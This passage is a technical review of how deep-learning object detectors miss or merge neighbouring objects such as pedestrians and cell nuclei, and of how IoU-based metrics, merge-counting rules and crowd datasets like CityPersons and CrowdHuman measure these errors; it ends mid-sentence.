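# Missed and merged object detections in deep vision systems: how to measure them and find their causes

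## How a detector lists objects, and where neighbours share its parts

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry gives a class ("pedestrian", "car", "cell nucleus"), a location and a confidence score. The location is usually a bounding box, an upright rectangle that fits tightly round the object. Segmentation models instead give a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object. Nearly all current detectors are deep neural networks. Robots and self-driving cars act on these lists, and biologists use them to count and measure cells, so a missing entry can do harm.

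When one person is partly in front of another, a detector can return a single box around both. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *Repulsion Loss*, found this error when they examined a pedestrian detector's mistakes on German street images. Some boxes enclosed several overlapping people, others had shifted from one person onto the next, and many of these wrong boxes had high confidence scores. The problem is older than deep learning. *Multiple object tracking with context awareness* (2014) reports that two pedestrians commonly trigger one larger box in detectors built on hand-designed image features.

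The medical counterpart is a pair of touching cell nuclei under a microscope. A common kind of software first labels every pixel as "cell" or "background", then joins adjacent cell pixels into objects. Schmidt, Weigert and colleagues (2018) point out in *Cell Detection with Star-convex Polygons* that a few wrong pixels along the border are enough to fuse the two nuclei. The count then falls by one, and the merged object has roughly twice the area of a single nucleus.

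### Missed, merged and split detections

A missed detection, or false negative, is an object that is present and annotated but has no matching output. "Annotated" means that a person has marked the object in the reference labels, or ground truth. A merged detection is one output box or mask that covers two or more separate objects. A split detection is one object that the detector returns as two or more.

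To decide what "matches", testers need a measure of overlap. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes or masks share, divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector returns a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.6. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) uses the common rule that an output counts as a match if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5.

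If a second pedestrian of the same size stands next to the first, so that their true boxes overlap by 10 pixels, one box around both is 70 pixels wide. Its IoU with either person is 4,000 / 7,000, or 0.57, which is high enough to pass. The evaluation counts the merged box as a detection of one person and records the other as missed. If the two people stand 15 pixels further apart, the box around both is 85 pixels wide and the IoU drops to 0.47. The same mistake then counts as two missed people plus a false positive, which is an output with no object to match.

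The two true boxes in the overlapping example have an IoU of 0.14 with each other, and neighbours this close are common. Wang and colleagues counted 3,157 annotated pedestrians in the validation set of CityPersons, a dataset of street scenes. Of these, 48.8% overlapped another pedestrian with an IoU above 0.1, and 26.4% did so with an IoU above 0.3.

Merges and splits need their own counting rule, and papers define it differently. In *nucleAIzer*, Hollandi, Szkalisity and colleagues (2020) count a nucleus as split when no single prediction matches it and two predicted objects each overlap at least 30% of it (15% each if there are more than two). For merges, they swap the roles of prediction and annotation. *Topograph* (2024) counts a merge whenever one predicted object overlaps two annotated ones. Read literally, that definition also counts a mask that extends a few pixels into the next cell,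 so merge counts under the two rules are not comparable.

### From pixels to a list

Suppose the two overlapping pedestrians appear in a street image of 640 by 480 pixels. Miller and colleagues divide object detection into four steps: the detector extracts features, proposes places where an object might be, refines and classifies those proposals, and removes duplicates.

First, the backbone, a network that developers usually take from image classification, turns the pixels into a coarser grid of vectors. In a convolutional network this grid is called the feature map, and each position on it is a feature cell. DETR, a detector that Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, has a backbone that typically shrinks each side of the image 32-fold. That leaves 20 × 15 cells here, each with 2,048 numbers, and the two pedestrians together span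 three or four columns. Many detectors also keep finer grids for small objects. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and represents each by one vector, its patch token; squares of 16 pixels would give 40 × 30 tokens here. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) built a fast detector on this type of backbone and reported that smaller patches raise accuracy but require more computation.

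Pixels outside a vector's own square can also influence it. The region of the image that can do so, called the vector's receptive field, grows with every layer because each convolution mixes in adjacent positions. In transformers, information can cross the whole image in one layer through self-attention, in which each token takes in a weighted sum of other tokens, although RF-DETR restricts some layers to windows of nearby tokens to save time. A neighbour's pixels can therefore change the vectors that describe a person even where the two do not overlap.

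A prediction slot is one place in a detector that can output an object. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first YOLO, in which each slot was a cell in a 7 × 7 grid over the image. The cell that contained an object's centre had to output that object. In other detectors, a slot is an anchor (a preset box at a grid position), a proposal (a candidate region) or a query (a learned vector).

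For each slot, the network computes a box and a score for every class. The software then discards everything that scores below a threshold, so a person can be missing from the final list even if the network placed a box well around them. Several slots often respond to the same object, so most detectors use non-maximum suppression (NMS), which deletes a box when it overlaps too much with a higher-scoring box of the same class. The remaining boxes form the final list.

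*Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a survey, sorts detectors into proposal-based, grid-based and query-based families. The first two largely match what most papers call two-stage and one-stage detectors. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain something, then classifies each region and corrects its box. One-stage detectors, such as RetinaNet and the YOLO series, skip the proposals and score every grid position or anchor directly. They rarely lack a candidate near an object, but later steps have far more candidates to sort through.

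Query-based detectors descend from DETR, which has 100 learned vectors called object queries. Each query uses attention to gather information from the feature map, then outputs either one object or the label "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each annotated object with its own query, choosing the set of pairs with the best total score. A pair scores well if the query gives the right class a high probability and places its box close to the true one. The unpaired queries learn to output "no object". Because the queries also exchange information with one another, the network learns to avoid duplicates and needs no NMS.

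The families have since become more alike. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-stage detector with two output heads on the same backbone. The dense head scores 8,400 positions and relies on NMS. The default head is trained to produce one output per object, so it needs no NMS, and it returns at most 300 detections. The dense head is usually slightly more accurate. RF-DETR lets users drop queries at run time to gain speed, but this also lowers the maximum number of objects it can list. A tester therefore needs to know which head and how many slots the deployed version uses, because the model's name does not determine either.

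| Detector | Prediction slot | Number for one image | Duplicate removal | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First YOLO | grid cell with two boxes | 49 cells, 98 boxes | NMS | Redmon and colleagues |
| Faster R-CNN | region proposal | 1,000 (640 × 480 image) | NMS | Miller and colleagues |
| RetinaNet | anchor | 163,206 (640 × 480 image) | NMS | Miller and colleagues |
| DETR | object query | 100 | learned in training | Carion and colleagues |
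| YOLO26, dense head | grid position | 8,400 | NMS | Jocher and colleagues |
| YOLO26, default head | grid position | at most 300 outputs | learned in training | Jocher and colleagues |

Segmentation models separate objects in one of two ways. Bottom-up models label pixels first and group them afterwards, as in the case of the fused nuclei; some add a third label for boundary pixels, to keep touching cells apart. Top-down models find the objects first and then work out the pixels of each. Mask R-CNN does this inside each detected box. YOLO26 computes a set of K shared maps P₁ … P_K for the whole image and K coefficients for each object i, and builds the mask as the weighted sum c_i1 P₁ + … + c_iK P_K. RF-DETR compares each query's vector with a vector for every pixel. StarDist, the method of Schmidt and colleagues, predicts a polygon from every cell pixel, defined by 32 distances to the cell's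 edge, and then uses NMS to choose among the polygons. In top-down models the slots determine how many objects there are, so a better mask step can't separate two nuclei that share a slot.

### Where two neighbours can share one part

The first part of a detector that neighbouring objects can share is a patch token or feature cell. When the border between two people runs through one square of the grid, a single vector has to carry information about both. The problem can be worse when one person stands in front of another. *DETR for Crowd Pedestrian Detection* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows a case where the centre of the hidden person's box falls on the body of the person in front, so the feature point assigned to the hidden person mostly describes the other one.

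Neighbouring objects can also share features through pooling, which replaces several vectors with their maximum or average. A two-stage detector pools the features inside each proposal, so where boxes overlap, it pools some of the neighbour's features too. *Occlusion-aware R-CNN* (2018) replaces this step with one that treats body parts separately and estimates how visible each part is. Attention can mix neighbours' features in a similar way. In a DETR variant where each query draws on a small set of positions, Lin and colleagues found that about a quarter of those positions lay outside the matched person's box and inside a neighbour's.

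Two objects can also compete for one prediction slot. Each grid cell in the first YOLO could output two boxes but only one class, and Redmon and colleagues name flocks of birds as a weak point. Such conflicts are rarer on a finer grid. *Objects as Points* (Zhou, Wang and Krähenbühl, 2019) uses a much finer one, with a step of 4 pixels, and loses an object only when two centres fall in the same cell. The paper reports 614 such pairs in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, which is under 0.1% of the dataset's objects.

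The least visible kind of sharing is between feature directions. A layer can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap (superposition), but traces of one object may then be mistaken for features of its neighbour. Even when the directions don't overlap, the network must still match each feature to the right object, a problem known as binding.

Duplicate removal can delete a correct detection even when every earlier step worked. Two touching nuclei that lie at a slant have almost the same upright bounding box, so NMS may remove one of them as a duplicate.

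Any of these routes can leave the list one object short, so the list alone does not identify the cause. Not every internal cause involves a neighbour. During training, many one-stage detectors assign an object only to grid points inside its box. Jocher and colleagues note that a very small box may contain no grid points, so the object contributes nothing to what the network learns. People in a distant crowd are both small and close together, so a tester who considers only their closeness may misidentify the cause of a missed detection.

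### Limits outside the network

Some objects are missing from the list because of a problem with the image or the reference labels. A person completely hidden behind a van, for example, has no pixels in the frame. Human observers who saw that person a moment earlier can still keep track of them. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) observe in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* that feedforward networks analyse each frame separately and cannot use past ones. A fair test on single images therefore accounts for visibility, the fraction of an object not hidden behind something else.

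The sensor and optics also limit what a network can separate. If the gap between two nuclei is narrower than a pixel, or the optics blur it away, a network can at best infer it from the overall shape. *Evaluating Very Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Nucleus Segmentation*, a study of brightfield microscopy (plain transmitted light, without fluorescent dye), traces both missed and merged nuclei to low contrast with the background, and further errors to contaminated samples and out-of-focus cells. Resizing can also remove a gap that the camera did record. The first YOLO, for example, scaled every image to 448 by 448 pixels before processing it. This loss comes from the software's settings, so a larger input size may restore the gap.

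Wrong annotations distort the count in either direction. If an annotator draws one outline round two nuclei, a detector that correctly separates them is marked as making a split error. If the annotator overlooks a pedestrian, a correct box counts as a false positive. Schmidt and colleagues removed images with labelling errors from their set of real micrographs before training or testing on it. Careful labelling does not prevent every mismatch, however. In the brightfield study, some nuclei were in slightly different places in the brightfield and fluorescence images, probably because loosely attached cells had moved between the two exposures.

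## Counting missed and merged boxes

Even when every annotation is right, the number of errors depends on how the evaluation software pairs output boxes with annotated objects. Cao, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Sort the output boxes by confidence score, highest first.
2. Take the first box and compute its IoU with every annotated object in the image that has no match yet.
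3. If the largest of these values exceeds 0.5, match the box to that object and count a true positive, or hit. Otherwise count a false positive.
4. Move on to the next box. When no boxes remain, count every unmatched object as a miss.

With several classes, the software repeats this for each class. The details differ between papers. Cao and colleagues require an IoU above 0.5, while Borji (2020), in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, also accepts exactly 0.5. If several boxes qualify for one object, Borji matches the object to the box with the highest score, while Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, match it to the box with the largest overlap. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists the overlap criterion and the handling of ambiguous matches among the choices a tester has to make.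 These choices rarely matter for an isolated object, but a merged box overlaps at least two objects, so its match is often ambiguous.

### One box around two people

Suppose two people stand side by side. Their true boxes have the same width w and height h, their centres are a distance d apart, and the detector returns one box that fits tightly around both. That box extends half a width beyond each centre, so it is w + d wide. It contains each true box completely, which makes the shared area wh and the combined area that of the large box:

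IoU = wh / ((w + d)h) = w / (w + d)

This explains why the two merged boxes in the previous section, 70 and 85 pixels wide, scored differently. If d is less than w, the true boxes overlap, the IoU is above 0.5, and the evaluation records one hit and one miss. If d is greater than w, there is a gap between the true boxes, the IoU is below 0.5, and the merge counts as two misses and a false positive. If d equals w, the true boxes touch, and the result depends on whether the software accepts an IoU of exactly 0.5.

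The result therefore stays the same from d = 0 to d = w and then changes abruptly. *Maximum Matching Accuracy* (2026) criticises threshold-based measures in general for both the insensitivity and the jumps. Changing the threshold t only moves the jump, because the merged box passes if d is at most w(1 − t)/t, which is a third of a width when t is 0.75. The COCO benchmark averages its results over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. If two people are half a width apart, their merged box has an IoU of 0.67, so it counts as a hit at four of these thresholds but not at the other six.

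The same calculation applies to other groups. For three equal boxes in a row, the merged box has an IoU of w/(w + 2d) with each. If the three boxes just touch, the IoU is 0.33, and the result is three misses and a false positive. If an adult's box is 40 by 100 pixels and a child's box touching it is 20 by 50, one box around both has an IoU of 0.67 with the adult's. The merged box still counts as a hit on the adult when the gap between the two is up to 20 pixels.

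A merged box can even go unrecorded as an error. Suppose the detector also returns a correct, higher-scoring box for the person on the left. The procedure matches that box first. If d is less than w, it then matches the merged box to the person on the right and records two hits and no errors. NMS would often delete the merged box before matching, because its IoU with the left person's box is also w/(w + d), but a detector without NMS, or with a high NMS threshold, can keep it.

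In video, the jump at the threshold recurs in every frame. A common score for trackers is multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false positives + identity switches) / annotated objects

The counts cover all frames, and an identity switch is a change in the tracker's label for a person. Adams (2019), in *A Continuous, Full-scope, Spatio-temporal Tracking Metric based on KL-divergence*, considers two equal tracks that a system merges into one. When each true box fills exactly half of the merged box, every frame has one miss among two objects, so MOTA is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. When each fills slightly less than half, every frame has two misses and a false positive, so MOTA is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. Adams proposes an error measure that has no threshold and is based on how the tracks' volumes overlap in space and time. In the same example, this error rises only from 1 to about 1.004.

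MOTA penalizes split tracks far less. Adams split five of ten 100-frame tracks in the middle, which added five identity switches across 1,000 annotated boxes and left MOTA at 0.995.

### What the summary scores show and hide

Precision is the share of output boxes that are hits, and recall is the share of annotated objects that have a hit. The miss rate is 1 minus recall. For the merged pair, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5 when d is less than w, and both are 0 once there is a gap between the two objects.

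Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve. To compute the curve, the software pools the boxes from all images, sorts them by score, and calculates precision and recall as it moves down the list. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes. AP measures how well the scores rank hits above false positives, but it includes low-scoring boxes that a deployed system would discard.

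Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Detection in Crowded Scenes*, tested a two-stage detector on CrowdHuman, a dataset with about 23 people per image. Replacing NMS with Soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, raised AP from 85.8 to 88.2. But at a score threshold of 0.7, both versions found the same number of people, 80,385 out of 99,481, so the gain came from boxes scoring below 0.7.

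Recall at a fixed score threshold is closer to what a user experiences, but a single figure can hide low recall on overlapping objects. On CityPersons, the street dataset from the previous section, the same type of detector found 90.6% of the people in the test. Chu and colleagues also measured recall separately for people whose box had an IoU above 0.5 with another person's. The detector found 64 of these 108 people (59.3%), compared with 92.9% of the others. The crowded group was only 7% of the total, so it had little effect on the overall figure. On CrowdHuman, recall was 64.9% for the crowded group and 85.0% for the others.

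These figures do not show how many of the missed people were included in a merged box. Two equal boxes of width w, side by side with their centres d apart, have an IoU of (w − d)/(w + d), which exceeds 0.5 only if d is less than a third of w. A merged box around a pair that overlaps this much has an IoU above 0.75 with each person, so the evaluation always counts one person as a hit and the other as an ordinary miss.

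Log-average miss rate, the usual metric in pedestrian detection, measures misses at score thresholds that give few false positives. The tester varies the threshold, records the miss rate at several points between 0.01 and 1 false positive per image, and averages the values, so a lower result is better. Chu and colleagues note that false positives with high scores greatly worsen the result. A confident merged box therefore worsens it more when there is a gap between the people, because only then does the box count as a false positive. In crowds, the limit on false positives can also push the score threshold very high. *PS-RCNN* (2020) reports that the threshold reached 0.95 in tests on crowded scenes, which excluded every box with a lower score. The paper used AP and recall instead.

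The Jaccard index, as papers on crowds use it, compares the final list with the annotations:

JI = matches / (output boxes + annotated objects − matches)

Its software uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the largest possible set of matches, instead of working down the list by score. For the merged pair, the index is 1/(1 + 2 − 1) = 0.5 before the jump and 0/3 = 0 after it. The index measures counting ability well, but papers report its best value over all score thresholds, and a deployed system may use a different threshold.

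The three scores can favour different settings of the same detector. Chu and colleagues varied the IoU threshold for NMS; a higher value lets more overlapping boxes through:

| NMS threshold | AP (higher is better) | Jaccard index (higher is better) | Log-average miss rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 44.6 |
| 0.5 | 85.8 | 79.8 | 42.9 |
| 0.6 | 88.1 | 79.4 | 45.4 |
| 0.7 | 87.1 | 74.4 | 56.5 |

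A threshold of 0.7 is better than 0.5 by AP but much worse by the other two scores, because the additional boxes include many false positives.

Summary scores can also mislead when a tester compares crowded images with sparse ones, because a higher mAP on crowded images doesn't prove that a detector detects neighbouring objects well. *Why Domain Matters* (2026) found that crowded underwater photographs scored about 8 points higher than sparse ones on mAP at an IoU of 0.5, but that misses were more likely in the crowded scenes at a fixed confidence threshold.

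### Counting merges directly

Some fields have long counted merges separately. According to *PopEval* (2019), a 2013 text detection competition used a measure that handled merged and split words, but the 2015 edition switched to one-to-one IoU matching, which doesn't account for them. *Spatio-Temporal Processing for Automatic Vehicle Detection in Wide-Area Aerial Video* (2020) counts one hit when a detection touches several vehicles and records the other vehicles as merges. It counts a vehicle as missed only if no detection touches it.

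Counting merges separately makes a difference in the paper's test on aerial images of car parks, which contained 205 vehicles. One algorithm initially produced 203 hits, 2 merges and no misses, along with 19,575 false positives. A clean-up step that removed small regions and closed gaps cut the false positives to 1,505, but it also reduced the hits to 134, with 47 merges and 24 misses. Without a merge category, the evaluation would have counted 71 vehicles as missing, even though the clean-up had fused two-thirds of them with their neighbours.

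An output can be counted as merged if it covers more than half the area of each of two or more annotated objects. This rule tolerates boxes that extend slightly too far, whereas counting every contact as a merge does not. Großkopf, Buzduga and colleagues (2026), in *Star Panoptic Quality*, apply the majority rule to masks, and swap the roles of outputs and annotations to find splits. They also require the merged mask to have an IoU above a chosen value with the whole group of objects.

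With that value at 0.5, four versions of the segmentation model Mask2Former merged 8.6% to 9.9% of the annotated objects in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and split fewer than 1%. For the version with the best overall score, 9.2% of objects were part of a merge and about 28% had no match. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, four models merged 4.0% to 5.3% of objects and split 0.9% to 2.6%. All these figures are averages over classes. They are for masks, so they do not give the merge rate of a box detector.

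Boxes need an additional condition because true boxes can overlap, whereas the masks in this method cannot. If two people 40 pixels wide stand with their centres 15 pixels apart, a perfect box for one covers 62.5% of the other's box and would count as a merge under the majority rule alone. A tester can avoid this by drawing the smallest box around all the objects that the output mostly covers, then counting a merge only if the output has a higher IoU with this group box than with any single object. The perfect box has an IoU of 1 with its own person and 0.73 with the group, so it is not a merge. The smallest box around both people has an IoU of 0.73 with each person and 1 with the group, so it is a merge.

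The tester should apply this rule before one-to-one matching, then check which members of the group also have their own output. An extra box around two people who each have a correct box is an error, but it does not make the list too short.

Even this version fails in some cases:

- When one person stands almost directly behind another, d is close to zero and the group box is nearly the same as either person's box. The output cannot show whether the detector merged the two or missed one.
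- A box of normal width that lies halfway between two overlapping people passes the test, although it may just be a badly placed box for one of them.
- Chains of overlap can hide a merge between masks. Suppose a mask covers a whole child and 40% of a much larger adult, and most of the mask's area lies on the adult. The method of Großkopf and colleagues then links the mask to the adult and leaves the child unmatched. They found such chains to be rare.
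- The annotations may themselves contain merges or splits. Großkopf and colleagues show brain scans in which one of three experts outlined two metastases as a single one. Their method can waive the penalty for objects on which experts disagree.

### Error types, and comparing two detectors

TIDE, the toolbox of Bolya and colleagues, sorts the errors behind a low AP into six types. It then corrects all errors of one type and measures how much AP rises. With its default thresholds, the types are:

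| Error type | Definition | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | change the class |
| Localisation | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of the right class | move the box onto the object |
| Both | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of another class | delete the box |
| Duplicate | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object that a higher-scoring box has matched | delete the box |
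| Background | IoU below 0.1 with every object | delete the box |
| Missed | unmatched object that no classification or localisation error explains | remove the object from the total |

TIDE has no "merged" error type because each of its definitions compares an output with one object at a time. If a single box covers two people whose own boxes overlap, TIDE counts a hit and a missed object. If there is a gap between the two people, it counts a localisation error for one and a missed object for the other. A single box around a row of more than ten touching people would have an IoU below 0.1 with each of them, so TIDE would label it background.

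The label also depends on the IoU threshold. For Mask R-CNN on COCO, Bolya and colleagues found that correcting localisation errors would add 6.2 points of AP at a threshold of 0.5 and 31.6 points at 0.8. Correcting missed objects would add 7.0 and 6.9 points. Merged boxes that pass at 0.5 and fail at 0.8 contribute to the increase in the localisation figure, but so do loose boxes around single objects.

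A tester who suspects merges should look at the localisation errors with the highest confidence scores and check the annotations too. Of the 100 most confident localisation errors that Bolya and colleagues examined, 30 were due to bad annotations. In some images, the annotators should have marked a group as a crowd. Miller and colleagues traced most of the errors that TIDE classes as localisation errors to the part of the detector that classifies boxes, so the category of an error does not show which part of the detector caused it.

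AP and TIDE evaluate one detector at a time, so they don't show whether two detectors with equal recall miss the same objects. In *Differences in Detection*, Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher (2026) match each detector's predictions to the annotated objects in the standard way, then sort the objects into four sets: found by both detectors, only by the first, only by the second, or by neither. For the objects that neither found, they compare the two detectors' TIDE error types in a table.

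In their example, they compared two versions of Mask R-CNN with different backbones. One had a slightly higher mAP and a much higher average recall, but the other found objects that the first missed. They also ran one detector on the same images with and without added noise. Noise caused many new misses, but the detector also found some objects that it had missed in the clean images. The total number of detections would have shown only the net loss.

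This comparison is useful for testing a remedy for merging because it shows which people a change recovered or lost. However, it covers only annotated objects, so it does not show new false positives. It can also be misleading when boxes are merged, because it is ambiguous which person a merged box should match. Suppose both detectors merge the same two overlapping people, but one box cuts off a few pixels on the left and the other a few on the right. The first box is matched to the right-hand person and the second to the left-hand person. Each detector then appears to have found someone the other missed, although both made the same mistake. Marking every object in a merged box before the comparison prevents this.

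### What a test report should state

Readers can interpret a count of misses and merges only if they know the IoU threshold, whether a value exactly at the threshold passes, the score threshold, and whether the matching was greedy or Hungarian. For a direct merge count, they also need to know the coverage rule. Papers can also define the same named score differently. *PS-RCNN* averages the log-average miss rate over nine points, while Cao and colleagues describe averaging it over eleven.

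The report should also break down the errors by distance to the nearest neighbour of the same class. For people side by side, a useful measure is the distance between centres divided by the average width of the two boxes. Natural boundaries are 1/3 and 1. Below 1/3, two equal boxes have an IoU above 0.5 with each other. Above 1, there is a gap between the boxes, and a merge is scored differently. For each range, the report should give the number of annotated objects, misses and merges. It should list false positives near neighbours in a separate column. *A Smart Classroom Behavior Analysis Framework* (2026), for instance, counts false positives caused by neighbouring people or by the edges where one person hides another.

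The closest ranges often contain few objects, so their results need confidence intervals. If the 108 crowded people in CityPersons were independent cases, the recall of 59.3% would have a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 69%. They are not independent, because people in the same group share lighting and blur, and one merged box affects at least two of them, so the interval should come from resampling whole images. The tester draws as many images as the test set contains, allowing duplicates, recalculates the result, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For video, the tester should resample whole sequences, since successive frames are nearly identical.

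A comparison of two detectors should use the same images for both in each draw. Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, did this with 10,000 draws to compare ways of choosing training images. In one test on driving scenes, their method gained 0.313 points of mAP over an alternative, with a 95% interval of 0.081 to 0.520. Because the trained networks stay fixed across draws, such an interval does not include the variation from retraining them. When Nakaya and colleagues repeated their main experiment with different random seeds, their method dropped from first to second of six on the driving scenes and rose from second to first on COCO.

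## Testing on road and crowd scenes sorted by crowding and visibility

A breakdown by neighbour distance needs enough objects with close neighbours, and ordinary driving images have few. The usual CityPersons benchmark figure also leaves out many partly hidden people, because it covers only the "reasonable" subset of people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) lists results for ten detectors published between 2018 and 2022. F2DNet had the lowest log-average miss rate on the reasonable subset, 8.7%, but 32.6% on people who were less than 65% visible. BGCNet had nearly the same rate on the reasonable subset, 8.8%, but 43.9% on the less visible people. Results on the reasonable subset alone would not show this difference between the two detectors.

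The reasonable subset can exclude even a person directly in front of the car if someone else partly hides them. Feifel and colleagues therefore sorted 2,549 people in the validation images by what, if anything, hid them, using the pixel masks that come with the photographs. Other people hid 438 of them, objects such as cars and traffic signs hid 364, and 130 were ambiguous. Of the clearly visible people, 348 were in the foreground and 1,269 in the background.

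A car's stopping distance separates foreground from background. At 30 km/h, with a low friction coefficient and 0.4 seconds of processing time, this distance is 22 metres including a safety margin. A person 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels high in these images at that distance. Because image height is inversely proportional to distance, the 50-pixel limit of the reasonable subset corresponds to more than 80 metres, which explains why distant people dominate it.

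Sorting people this way changed the ranking of detectors. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, 11 on each of four backbones, and measured the miss rate in the foreground while limiting only the false positives unrelated to any pedestrian. The backbones that ranked second and last on the reasonable subset swapped places in the foreground, with miss rates of 2.8% and 1.9% respectively. The difference amounts to about three people, so it is weak evidence that one backbone is safer, but it does show that the benchmark ranking isn't enough to decide which one is.

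Their matching rule is poorly suited to studying merges because one box can count for two people. A clearly visible person counts as found if any box has an IoU above 0.5 with them, even when that box fits a hidden neighbour better.

### Which properties to record for each object

For each object, a tester should record at least its visibility, its distance, the gap to its nearest neighbour, and the classes of both objects.

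Papers compute visibility in different ways. CityPersons divides the area of a box around the visible part of a person by the area of a box around the whole body. If a suitcase hides one lower corner of the person, the two boxes can still be the same size, and the person then counts as 100% visible. Feifel and colleagues divide the number of visible pixels by the area of the whole-body box. Even a completely visible person doesn't fill a rectangle, so Feifel and colleagues look for occlusion only where this value is below 0.6.

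Subset definitions vary too, so scores on "heavy" occlusion subsets are comparable only if the visibility limits match. Feifel and colleagues define "heavy" occlusion in CityPersons as visibility below 65%. *Semantic Head Enhanced Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd* (2019) uses the same word on the same dataset for people who are 20% to 65% visible, which leaves out the hardest cases. In the CrowdHuman dataset, "heavy" means less than 30% visible.

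Which part of a body is visible can also affect how easily it is recognised, even when the visible fraction is the same. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examined detectors trained on CityPersons and found that hiding any of the joints it considered, from ankle to ear, significantly raised the miss rate. The detectors were also more likely to miss people who stood with their legs together or appeared side-on.

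Some papers select crowded images instead of crowded people. *Double Anchor R-CNN for Human Detection in a Crowd* (2019) built its crowded test sets from images with at least one pair of people whose boxes had an IoU above 0.5. An image with one such pair and ten isolated pedestrians passes this filter, and the ten isolated pedestrians dominate the result. Sorting individual people by crowding keeps isolated pedestrians out of the crowded group.

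Crowding and visibility are hard to separate in real photographs. A full-body box in CityPersons is always 0.41 times as wide as it is tall, or about 0.70 metres wide for a person 1.7 metres tall. If two people of that height walk shoulder to shoulder, with their centres 0.5 metres apart, their boxes have an IoU of only 0.17. For an IoU above 0.5, their centres must appear less than 0.23 metres apart, which puts one person largely behind the other. Low recall for people whose boxes overlap this much could therefore come from the neighbour's presence or from how much of the person's body is hidden.

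To separate the effect of lost pixels from the effect of having a neighbour of the same class, testers can compare people of equal visibility and size, some hidden by another person and some by a car or a wall. If the detector misses more of those behind another person, the neighbour's class also matters. The comparison is imperfect because cars tend to hide the legs, while people tend to hide one side of the body. Artificial scenes can control which part is hidden.

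### CityPersons and CrowdHuman

*CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) added person boxes to 5,000 street photographs from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. For each pedestrian or rider, an annotator drew a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, and software turned the line into a full-body box of fixed proportions. The software also drew the tightest box around the person's visible pixels. The paper defines the "occlusion ratio" as the area of the visible box divided by the area of the full box. This is the fraction visible, so the fraction occluded is 1 minus this value.

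For *CrowdHuman*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2018) searched the web for pictures using about 150 phrases, such as "students playing basketball", and discarded pictures with few people or little overlap between them. Annotators drew three boxes for each person: one around the head, one around the visible part, and one around the whole body, including an estimate of anything hidden. Shao and colleagues warn that annotators may disagree about the hidden part. A detector can therefore lose a match because its estimate of that part differs from the annotator's.

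The two datasets differ greatly in how much people overlap. Shao and colleagues counted the following in the training images:

| Average per image | CityPersons | CrowdHuman |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6.47 | 22.64 |
| Pairs with IoU above 0.3 | 0.96 | 9.02 |
| Pairs with IoU above 0.5 | 0.32 | 2.40 |
| Pairs with IoU above 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Groups of three with overlap above 0.1 | 0.30 | 8.70 |

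At these rates, the 500 validation images of CityPersons would contain about 160 pairs with overlap above 0.5, and the 4,370 of CrowdHuman about 10,500, so CrowdHuman is large enough to measure recall in narrow ranges of overlap. It can't be used to measure how often such overlaps occur in driving, because its images were selected for overlap and many do not show streets.

Neither dataset fully covers the densest crowds. Where annotators can't tell individuals apart, they mark an ignore region, and the evaluation disregards detections there, so a merged box inside the region doesn't lower the detector's score. The CrowdHuman training set has 99,227 ignore regions, although some mark statues and other human-like objects.

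Recent results on CrowdHuman have improved more in AP than in miss rate. *Density-based Object Detection in Crowded Scenes* (Zhao, Wan and Chan, 2025) starts from the same two-stage baseline detector as Chu and colleagues. Its best version combines new training and duplicate-removal rules with Chu and colleagues' method. This raised AP from 85.8 to 92.2 and the Jaccard index from 79.8 to 82.6, but lowered the log-average miss rate only from 42.9 to 41.1. Much of the AP gain may again come from low-scoring boxes.

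Small detectors for cheap hardware score lower. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) reports an AP of 80.9 on CrowdHuman for a network with 2.53 million parameters, about the same AP as a model with 19.9 million. On CityPersons, the network found 52.9% of people, with a precision of 79.7% and an AP of 62.1. Zhao and colleagues report 96.7 on CityPersons, but they tested on the reasonable subset with enlarged images, so the 35-point difference does not measure the detectors' quality. None of these scores separates hidden people from visible ones.

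### Following missed people through video

A person missed in one video frame may be detected in the next, so the number of missed boxes doesn't measure how many people a system loses altogether. *GateTrace* (He, Yu and Wong, 2026) studied this in systems that count people walking through an entrance. These systems run a detector on each frame, and a tracker then links each person's boxes over time. In stadium tunnels, one system recorded 103 of 129 crossings by clearly visible people, but only 40 of 138 by people who were mostly hidden.

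The stadium annotations did not follow each person from frame to frame, so He and colleagues turned to MOT20, a public set of crowd videos. It gives each pedestrian a lasting identity, a full-body box, and a visibility value. They then proceeded as follows:

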